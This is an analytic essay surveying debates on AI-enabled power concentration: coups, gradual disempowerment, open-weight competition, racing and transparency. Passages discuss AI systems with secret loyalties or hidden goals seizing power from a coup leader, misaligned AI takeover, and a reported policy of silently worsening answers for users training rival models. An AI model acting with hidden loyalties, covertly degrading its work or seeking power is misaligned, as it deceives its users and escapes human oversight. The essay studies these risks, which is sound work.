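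In one of the two largest routes to seizing power, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This requires no coup, because the autocrat already rules at home and only has to extend that rule abroad. In the other, a democracy's head of government allies with a leading AI company. The alliance solves the main problem each would face alone, since the company could not defeat the state and the head of government could not build the technology.

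nonplus rates company leaders as less dangerous mainly because they have to get past their own governments, which can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. Davidson and colleagues worry more about them where secret loyalties are concerned. These views are compatible, since a secret loyalty is one of the few ways in which a company leader could get past a government without its noticing.

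### Coups in rich democracies are rare

Many people find the scenario far-fetched because coups almost never succeed in rich democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy had ever fallen with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, roughly $14,000 in today's money. The EuroSafeAI post suggests that Turkey may now be an exception but accepts the general pattern.

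The post also explains what has protected these democracies. Autocrats often guard against coups by setting one armed force against another, while democracies rely more on legitimacy, the number of people who could block a takeover, and professional norms. Legitimacy helps settle the coordination game because officers must guess whom their colleagues will obey, and they can expect them to obey the elected government. Norms make that guess safer because each officer knows the others learned the same rules.

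All of these protections work only if the plotters need people. Obedient robot soldiers would not have to guess what the others will do, and no robot would refuse out of professional pride. The historical record is therefore weak evidence about a country that has automated its army and civil service. But it remains good evidence about every country today, because none has done so, and it will become weaker only as automation proceeds.

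The historical record is also less reassuring about elected leaders who try to seize power than about generals who do. An elected leader who dismantles checks on their power from within the government starts with legitimacy that a rebellious general lacks. Officials and soldiers who would have resisted a junta may be unsure when the president has gone too far, particularly if each step has some legal justification.

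### Rivals, governments and citizens could resist

Anyone trying to seize power would face opponents with their own AI. If several developers have similar models, a company leader who misuses one can expect the others to help the government respond. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier. They still consider it serious when there are several, because a head of government could use the office to gain control of AI no matter who built it.

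Governments have strong powers to restrain companies. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for all customers until the end of the month. But these powers don't help when the government itself is trying to escape the checks on its power. Other branches of the state would have to act while there were still officials to enforce judges' orders and legislators' votes.

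Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders controlled only one country, foreign states might also stop them from entrenching their rule permanently. That is less likely if the country has a large lead in AI, or if governments have signed treaties not to interfere with one another.

Citizens can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders greater scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. This evidence matters while rulers still depend on the public. Activists who expose a corrupt minister can start a strike or make the government lose an election, but a ruler with an automated economy and police force could stay in power after either.

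Fear of a coup can encourage one. A commenter on the post announcing the coups report suggested that leaders who believe in the danger might install allies at AI laboratories, or speed up the race with China, to make sure any takeover favoured their side. Another replied that only one person or small group can win that way, so almost everyone does better by cooperating to prevent any coup. The reply is right about most people's interests, but a president or chief executive with a large lead may judge the odds differently.

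### A ruler would have to trust the AI and its engineers

Gunitsky's main objection is that a dictator who used automation would still depend on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and the ruler cannot judge such technical work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers would decide which threats the ruler heard about. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for information. A future ruler would rely on software instead, and engineers who preferred the challenger could delay an alert by a few hours.

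The Russian government seems to know how much it needs IT specialists. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them deferments from military service and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Most autocracies are even more dependent on others, because they cannot build frontier AI and have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre on which the United Arab Emirates is basing its plans, so American companies under American law will run some of the systems its government uses.

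This is a serious problem for the ruler, but it gives the public no more say than before. If a dictator depends on 50 engineers instead of a million officials, far fewer people have the power to refuse. The dependence might also be temporary. Gunitsky writes that AI systems will need engineers for the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher he spoke to expected them to become fully autonomous soon.

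A ruler without engineers would have to trust the AI. If the systems were plainly unreliable, few people would risk a coup with them. A system that hides goals of its own is a harder case. Davidson and colleagues think a coup with such AI might succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the coup leader. The leader would have removed the people who could check the systems, because most of them would have opposed the coup, and would then have few ways to notice the danger.

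*AI-enabled coups* argues that the subject deserves more work even if rule by a few people would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion. If human takeover loses 10 per cent of the future's value and AI takeover loses all of it, then a human takeover that ruled out an AI takeover would be worth having whenever the chance of AI takeover exceeded 10 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on a human coup actually ruling out an AI takeover. Another commenter answered that a coup attempt would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, and that the coup leader would have trouble noticing the danger for the same reason. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduced 80,000 Hours' article on concentrated power, records a related complaint that most takeovers will involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so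 it may be hard to tell at the time which of them is in charge.

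## The view that ordinary people lose influence even if nobody seizes power

Two works argue that most people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to seize power, because companies and governments would gradually stop needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to economies, states and cultures. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on money and compares states that depend on AI profits with states that depend on oil revenue.

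Drago and Laine expect a small group of owners and officials to be left in control, at least for a while. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could keep losing influence until even the owners have little, because AI systems would make the important decisions.

### Why institutions need people now

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep large institutions roughly in line with their wishes through explicit and implicit control. They exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. They have implicit control because they do the institutions' work and thinking, and can refuse or leave. Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

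If AI does the work, people's implicit control fades, and their explicit control weakens with it. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money to spend. Citizens can still vote, but they will find it harder to judge a government whose rules AI systems write and apply.

Ordinary people could lose influence without anyone wanting them to. Suppose a town council buys an AI system to handle housing applications because it is faster and cheaper than staff. Neighbouring councils do the same to keep local taxes down. Each decision is sensible, and voters may well approve. Ten years later, no official understands how the system ranks applicants, and the staff who might have objected to an unfair rule have left.

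People could begin to lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people working with AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

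Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People lose relative power when their share of influence falls, even if they live better than before. They lose absolute power when they can no longer get things they once could, including food and shelter in the worst case. People could live comfortably for decades while losing relative power, but they would have fewer means of preventing an absolute loss.

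### How wealth, policy and public opinion reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one part of society to spread to others. The most direct link is between wealth and policy. Companies that replace staff with AI earn more, and they can spend some of the money on lobbying and campaign donations. In return they may get cheaper electricity or lower taxes on machines, which make it profitable to replace more staff. Officials can go along with this without being bribed, because a government that collects much of its revenue from AI companies will hesitate to slow them down.

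Wealth also shapes public opinion. Companies invest in the AI-made news, entertainment and companions that hold people's attention best, and the profits pay for more. As people get used to AI in these roles, they object less to it in others, so the market grows. Kulveit and colleagues also fear a slower change, in which an automated economy lets cultures develop without having to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly sceptical reply, praises their point that cultures have so far had to do this.

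Public opinion and policy also influence each other, since voters choose governments and governments influence what schools teach and what media companies may do. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole spiral starts with culture. In its account, a distorted culture produces distorted politics and then bad economic rules, which speed up AI adoption and distort the culture further. The paper treats social media's influence on elections as proof that this has begun, although researchers still dispute how large that influence was.

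Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a simpler loop in which AI increases inequality, inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less about inequality. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* offers some evidence for the first link. It describes UK research in which the highest earners held the most wealth and got the smallest share of their income from wages, so they would gain most if AI raised the returns to capital. AI is also more likely to assist them in their jobs than to replace them.

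A feedback loop can amplify a change by a limited amount. If each round adds half as much change as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, or twice the original change. The change grows without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the last. Nobody has measured which kind of loop connects AI wealth to policy or opinion, so the loops are a reason to expect a push in one direction, but how far it would go is uncertain.

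### How people can get richer and still lose power

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, as opposed to income from owning capital. A standard economic model shows what decides it:

Y = (0.4Kʳ + 0.6Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of AI capital (computers, software and robots), L is the amount of labour, and r sets how easily AI can take the place of people. If competition pays labour and capital according to what an extra unit of each adds to output, then:

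labour share = 0.6Lʳ ÷ (0.4Kʳ + 0.6Lʳ)

Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. AI and people are easy to substitute for each other when r = 0.5, but when r = −0.5 they are complements, so extra AI is of little use without people to work with it. For example, if K = 10 and r = 0.5, then Kʳ is 3.16 and the denominator of the labour share is 0.4 × 3.16 + 0.6 = 1.86. The labour share is 0.6 ÷ 1.86, or 32 per cent. Output is 1.86², or about 3.5, so total wages are about 1.1.

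| AI capital (K) | Labour share if substitutes | Total wages if substitutes | Labour share if complements | Total wages if complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 32% | 1.1 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.8 | 94% | 2.3 |

When AI substitutes easily for people, total wages more than quadruple, but capital owners' income rises from 0.4 to 18.4. The owners start with two-thirds as much as workers to spend on land, newspapers or political campaigns, and end with nearly seven times as much. Workers also end up with higher pay than when AI is a complement (2.8 against 2.3), even though their share is far smaller. Rising pay therefore doesn't show whether workers are keeping their relative power, which depends on how easily AI can replace them.

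The model's fixed labour weight of 0.6 is an optimistic assumption for workers. It means that people keep the same place in production, so more AI capital never lowers their wages. Kulveit and colleagues show a path on which wages rise at first and then collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. This collapse can be approximated in the model by lowering labour's weight to 0.05 and raising capital's to 0.95. With K = 100 and r = 0.5, total wages are then 0.48, which is less than workers earned at the start.

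The labour share is already falling in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 per cent for businesses outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). As in the model, workers were still getting slightly richer as their share fell. Hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent.

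AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in American workers' share of income, because most of the fall came too early. The share was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The economist Gregory Daco says the recent productivity gains also predate AI (cited in Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

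Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, still saw "relatively little displacement" of workers in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought the outcome would depend largely on competition. Small businesses could thrive if competition makes AI a cheap commodity, but if a few companies win, income will keep moving to their owners.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

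Drago and Laine begin with what a government gains from its people. Most rich states get most of their income from taxes on workers and their employers, so money spent on schools and roads comes back later as revenue. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It needs wells and pipelines, but educating its citizens adds little to its budget.

Many resource-rich countries have done badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* (Frankel, 2026) defines the curse as the harm a commodity boom can do to a country's overall growth. Drago and Laine emphasise one cause, the rulers' weak incentive to invest in people. They expect AI that replaces workers to weaken this incentive too, and call the result the intelligence curse.

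Drago and Laine also propose tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their largest customers. They would conclude that the curse is taking hold if that share approached what oil supplies in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). In 2022 taxes on all companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

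They think the effect would be stronger than it is in oil states. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because it knows its oil will run out. A state with highly capable AI might have neither reason to invest in its citizens.

But oil wealth does not always leave a population poor. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine's figures show that this is wrong about Oman, where child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each country had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Yet Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

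The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced. Autocrats who had good reason to fear a revolt, as in Oman, built welfare states to prevent one.

Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine contrast it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is rich in minerals but one of the poorest countries in the world. A reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected, fairly, that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine have better evidence in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

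The record of oil states therefore supports a narrower claim than "curse" suggests. A government that doesn't need its people's work has one less reason to serve them, but other reasons may be enough. AI would probably weaken the fear of revolt that worked in Oman, because a ruler could use it to find plotters early and send drones against rebels. It less directly threatens the institutions that protected Norway, which were in place before the oil wealth arrived. Rich democracies would also have their institutions in place before the wealth from AI arrived.

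### Whether elections would lose their force

The obvious reply to both works is that voters can tax AI profits and share out the money. The state can compel companies to pay, so voters would not have to rely on the owners' kindness. Most retired people do no paid work, yet governments send them pensions, partly because they vote. Reuters also reports that a voter backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026.

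Those who doubt this reply think votes have force because of what voters can do between elections. Drago and Laine draw on a study of how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power spread as rulers came to need these soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar argument about modern times in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He attributes the rise of democracy more to competition between nations than to moral progress, and thinks democracy could be short-lived.

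If citizens lost their economic and military importance, a government could more easily ignore an election result, but doing so would still be a deliberate seizure of power. Elections could also matter less even if governments respected the results. Parties might depend on the same few donors, and voters might learn about politics mainly from those donors' products. Each party might also reject high taxes on AI for fear that the industry would move abroad. Drago and Laine argue similarly that a country that taxed AI to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, could fall behind its rivals.

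Pensions are also a weaker precedent than they seem. Retired people live among workers who pay taxes and expect pensions of their own. If almost nobody earned wages, nearly the whole electorate would depend on taxes from a few companies.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution protects people's incomes from the market by making them rely on the state, at a time when the state relies less on them. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the state would fail them. *Position* argues that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. A law that voters win while employers still need their work may be hard to repeal later.

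Demand for human work might also persist. Many parents will want a human teacher for their children however good the software is. If people spend a growing share of their income on such work as AI makes everything else cheap, labour's share could hold up or even rise, as it does in the model when AI and people are complements. Drago and Laine reply that wanting a human teacher is not enough, because somebody has to fund the school. Their reply is weaker for private spending, since rich owners may happily pay for human musicians, cooks and nurses, but these workers would have little leverage over the owners.

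Some critics doubt that people would lose this much influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for decades, people would keep many of the jobs that give them leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the gradual paths require AI systems that fail to do what people want, and finds these paths much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. That criticism applies more to Kulveit and colleagues than to Drago and Laine, because AI that faithfully served its owners would be enough to make everyone else unnecessary to them. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the danger to democratic institutions seriously but presents it as a tail risk, meaning one that is severe but unlikely.

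A loss of relative power is not always bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), observed that groups often lose influence as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning, because the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. Whether such a loss concentrates power depends on who gains the influence. The decline of the aristocracy spread it to many more people, whereas the intelligence curse would shift it from most people to a few.

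## The case that power stays spread out, and the case for having few developers

AI could also spread influence to more people, as the Industrial Revolution did. If many companies offer similar models, users may get most of the benefit and may not have to accept any one developer's terms. Some people accept that a few developers will hold a lot of power, but think having many developers would be more dangerous because each would rush to beat the rest.

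### How price competition could pass the gains to users

When firms sell nearly identical products and each could serve the whole market, they compete mainly on price. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $1 to serve a unit and charges $3 for it. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it wins every customer. Its rival then charges $2.80, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $1, because below that each sale loses money. A customer who values a unit at $5 gains $2 by buying it at $3 and $4 by buying it at $1.

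In October 2024, Korinek thought the AI market looked much like this. In *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article about his paper with Vipra, he counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut its cost of generating output by 92 per cent since March 2023, and some observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of serving customers.

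But at $1 a unit, neither developer in the example recovers any of its training costs, so a price war may later drive developers out of the market. Low prices will last only if new rivals keep entering or something else limits what the survivors can charge.

### Open-weight models as a check on developers

Open-weight models could set that limit. Many hosting companies can run the same free model, and competition among them keeps its price near the cost of the computing. The developer of a closed model can then charge extra only for being better:

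highest price for the closed model = cost of running the open model + extra value of the closed model

If an open model costs $1 a unit to run and is worth $5 to a customer, and a closed model is worth $6, the customer will pay at most $1 + ($6 − $5) = $2 a unit for the closed model. This is true even if only one closed developer is left.

Open weights also limit more than a developer's power over prices. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski complains that it had assumed the decision was its to make. Anthropic could not have silently worsened answers for a researcher running downloaded weights.

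The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think open models will stay close to the frontier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they put the gap between the best AI capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The main techniques for building AI are common knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Distillation also helps developers behind the frontier keep up.

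This check works only while someone pays to train good models and gives them away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases since 2023, and Chinese companies made most of the recent ones. Those companies could stop releasing them for commercial reasons or because their government tells them to.

### Why slow adoption would give institutions time

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to respond. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform economies. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. AI seemed to be following this pattern in August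 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

On this view, a capable model does not by itself give its owner power. A company with the best model still has to persuade each hospital, bank and ministry to rely on it, and careful institutions begin with minor tasks. In the meantime, rivals can copy the model and legislatures can pass laws. Governments also remain stronger than companies for now.

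Narayanan and Kapoor do not think power will stay dispersed without effort. They list its concentration among the serious risks of AI even if AI turns out to be "normal", and they want governments to promote competition, open models and a variety of regulators. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument applies more to markets and jobs than to coups. Slow adoption would delay a coup that needed an automated army. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of a company chief who used an unreleased model for hacking.

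### Citizens with AI of their own

If AI makes expertise cheap, citizens can use that expertise to check the people who govern them. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. They gained about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so AI's advantage may be that it takes less effort.

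Citizens can check what politicians do as well as what they say. In 2016, Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie that examined the expense claims of members of parliament and published the suspicious ones. Few volunteers would have had time to check so many receipts by hand.

AI also makes it cheaper for governments to watch citizens, as Page acknowledges. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for some 16 million people, or about one for every 60. An AI agent could watch each citizen at a fraction of the cost. According to a study Page cites, local unrest in China led governments to seek more facial-recognition technology.

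A police force can act on what it finds, but a citizen who discovers a false expense claim needs a newspaper, court or election to act on it. AI therefore helps citizens most where such institutions already work. Page adds that the models must serve each user's interests, and that AI companies must have little central control over the models' answers. His hopeful scenario depends on power over AI already being dispersed, so it is not separate evidence that power will stay dispersed.

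### Why fewer developers might be safer

A government can keep inspectors inside three companies far more easily than inside 40. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, but they grant that governments can monitor developers if there are only a few.

Having fewer developers also lowers the chance that one of them releases a dangerous model, which nobody can recall if its weights are open. Suppose each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. The chance that at least one does so is about 6 per cent with three developers (1 − 0.98³) and 45 per cent with 30.

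In December 2026, after US security agencies issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities nobody had thought of. He wrote that some might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Such a lead might let defenders repair vulnerable systems before attackers get the same tools.

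Competition can also make each developer more reckless. Suppose three equally placed labs compete for a prize worth $900 billion, and a catastrophe would leave all of them with nothing. Each lab expects $300 billion on average. If one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point by testing for an extra month, it gains 1 per cent of $300 billion, or $3 billion. But if the delay cuts its chance of winning from 33 to 31 per cent, it loses 2 per cent of $900 billion, or $18 billion, so it does not wait. If all three waited, their chances of winning would not change, and each would gain $9 billion from the combined 3-point fall in risk. A lab with no rivals would also gain $9 billion from waiting, because it would expect the whole prize.

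*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, analyses this problem for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and less on safety. Once enough companies have entered, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

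### What a lead could buy

Anthropic's leaders make a related case about countries. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a near-frontier model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he could worry about racing and still support limits on chip exports. He was worried about a race in which the United States and China were evenly matched. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies should have a large lead, which it says would also strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. It wants tighter controls on distillation and on Chinese labs' access to advanced chips. But the company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

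An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an idea of how much safety a lead could buy. Gan describes the danger at any moment as

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where λ is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, h is the danger of having models of the current capability at all, v is the speed at which capability grows, k is the danger added per unit of new capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause in capability research, v is zero while S keeps growing, so every later step is less dangerous.

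In Gan's illustrative version, S grows by 0.086 a month. A leader that paused for three months and then continued would reduce the danger at each later level of capability by 23 per cent (a factor of e^(−0.26)). A year's pause would reduce it by 64 per cent. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured it. If safety research taught researchers nothing, S would stay the same, and a pause would only prolong exposure to h.

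For a lead to improve safety, the leader also has to use the extra time for safety work, and it might use that time to extend its lead instead. Followers may also catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a country races for an advantage, its opponents become more likely to race. Trying to gain time for caution could therefore leave everyone with less time.

### Why advocates of openness do not trust a careful few

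Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he thinks many leaders of frontier labs are serious people trying to do right. But he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. When only a few companies can study the best models, outsiders cannot easily find mistakes in them. He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own computing power, though he concedes it could not match the largest labs' budgets.

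*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made an earlier version of this argument against licensing AI development. A company that owns a powerful model can use all of it, while the public gets only a restricted service. People who want power will therefore try to steal the model or get into the companies and government departments that control it. This is a serious objection to relying on a few developers, because an ambitious head of government would have fewer companies to win over.

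Kapoor and Narayanan add that limits on access to AI are brittle. If a model leaks or training becomes much cheaper, a society that relied on keeping AI scarce will have few other defences. Software built on the same model also shares that model's weaknesses, just as the computers infected by worms in the 2000s shared the flaws of Windows. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and helping hospitals find flaws in their software.

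Enforcing scarcity would also give governments a lot of power. Kapoor and Narayanan think officials would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed those limits, and encryption now protects online banking.

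Companies that ask for restraint may also benefit from it. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) called for slower growth in capabilities. In response, Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Thompson (2026, *Frontier Overhangs*) thought the proposal might be sincere but would also help the leading labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people frightened by AI might trade away too much liberty for safety (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*), but OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed.

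A rule can be good even if companies support it out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita notes that companies may support industry-wide rules because they would all prefer a slower race. But their self-interest is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules.

### Keeping companies level without making them race

Both concerns are justified, and they conflict. Cotra considers keeping several AI companies level with each other so that none gains unchecked power. She warns that a tighter race would leave them less slack to keep their AI under control, and that such a balance would be hard to engineer anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter acknowledging that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

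In Gan's model, a common rule can slow several labs without removing any of them, so the conflict may not be inevitable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A shared limit on research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than either figure.

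A promise by one company would do much less. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to caution, but in Gan's model they slow down only part of the way.

Gan also finds that complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published each discovery at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone's models. Real open releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep much of their work private. Gan's model also leaves out terrorists who might use what the labs publish.

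In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks it would slow the AI race. But it would exempt internal models, where a secret lead is most dangerous, so a company could keep its best systems to itself.

### What each side assumes about speed

Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the usual forecast of superintelligence combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast it will get there. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with believers in a sudden takeoff mainly about how soon and how directly those capabilities will change the world.

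People who expect power to stay dispersed have to assume that a lead of a few months will give only a small advantage. If automated AI research greatly sped up progress, open-weight models only a few months behind could be much less capable than the leader's. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. His 2025 essay with Kapoor went further, arguing that slow adoption would limit AI's impact however fast the methods improved. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, but less convincing for a developer that uses its own models for AI research or hacking, since it needs few outside institutions to cooperate.

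The case for having few developers holds only if progress is fast enough to make racing an urgent danger but slow enough for a lead to be useful. In Gan's illustration, a three-month pause removes less than a quarter of the later danger. Faster progress would give the leader less time to solve harder problems while making it more powerful relative to everyone else. Anyone who wants a single leader because AI is advancing quickly therefore has to explain who could restrain that leader.

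AI capabilities may also advance faster than institutions adopt them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, while Altman admitted that society and the economy were taking longer to adapt than he had expected. If both are right, developers could be using extremely capable AI internally while most other institutions have barely begun to use it.

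## The case for transparency as the first safeguard

A company that keeps its best AI for internal use can gain a large advantage before anyone outside knows about it. Supporters of transparency argue that most ways of seizing power with AI depend on such concealment. If outsiders could see what a developer has built, how its leaders use it and whose orders it follows, they could intervene while they were still able to.

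### Why a power grab needs secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that three to nine months usually pass between a company developing a frontier capability and the public hearing about it. He expected company leaders to lengthen that gap once AI could automate their research, because they would fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster, or lead the government to shut them down. The Manhattan Project's leaders likewise kept it secret from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

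The faster research goes, the larger the gain in capability such a delay hides. In the meantime, a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide how to use it. Kokotajlo says their decisions would include whether the security team may use the AI to work out which employees might leak, and whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagree. He thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their position. For example, they might fear prosecution for earlier recklessness if they gave up control, and ask the AI how to avoid it.

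Kokotajlo also expects the company to tell the president early. If an employee exposed a project the White House knew nothing about, the government might close it, but a president who was already involved would be more likely to call the employee a traitor. Secrecy would protect both partners in this alliance between a head of government and an AI company, which nonplus ranked as one of the two most likely routes to rule by a few people.

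Exposure would let others respond. A board that learned its chief executive had restricted the best model to four people could demand an explanation or dismiss the executive. Rivals could warn the government, or the public if the government was involved. Courts can rule only on cases brought to them, and voters can punish only what they know about. Publicity also helps people coordinate. An officer who reads about a plot in the newspaper knows that other officers have read about it too, and can refuse to take part with more confidence that they will do the same.

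Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse by speeding up the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already racing as hard as they could and foreign spies would learn the secrets anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, publish their reasons for thinking their systems safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. He does not want companies to publish model weights, which terrorists could use.

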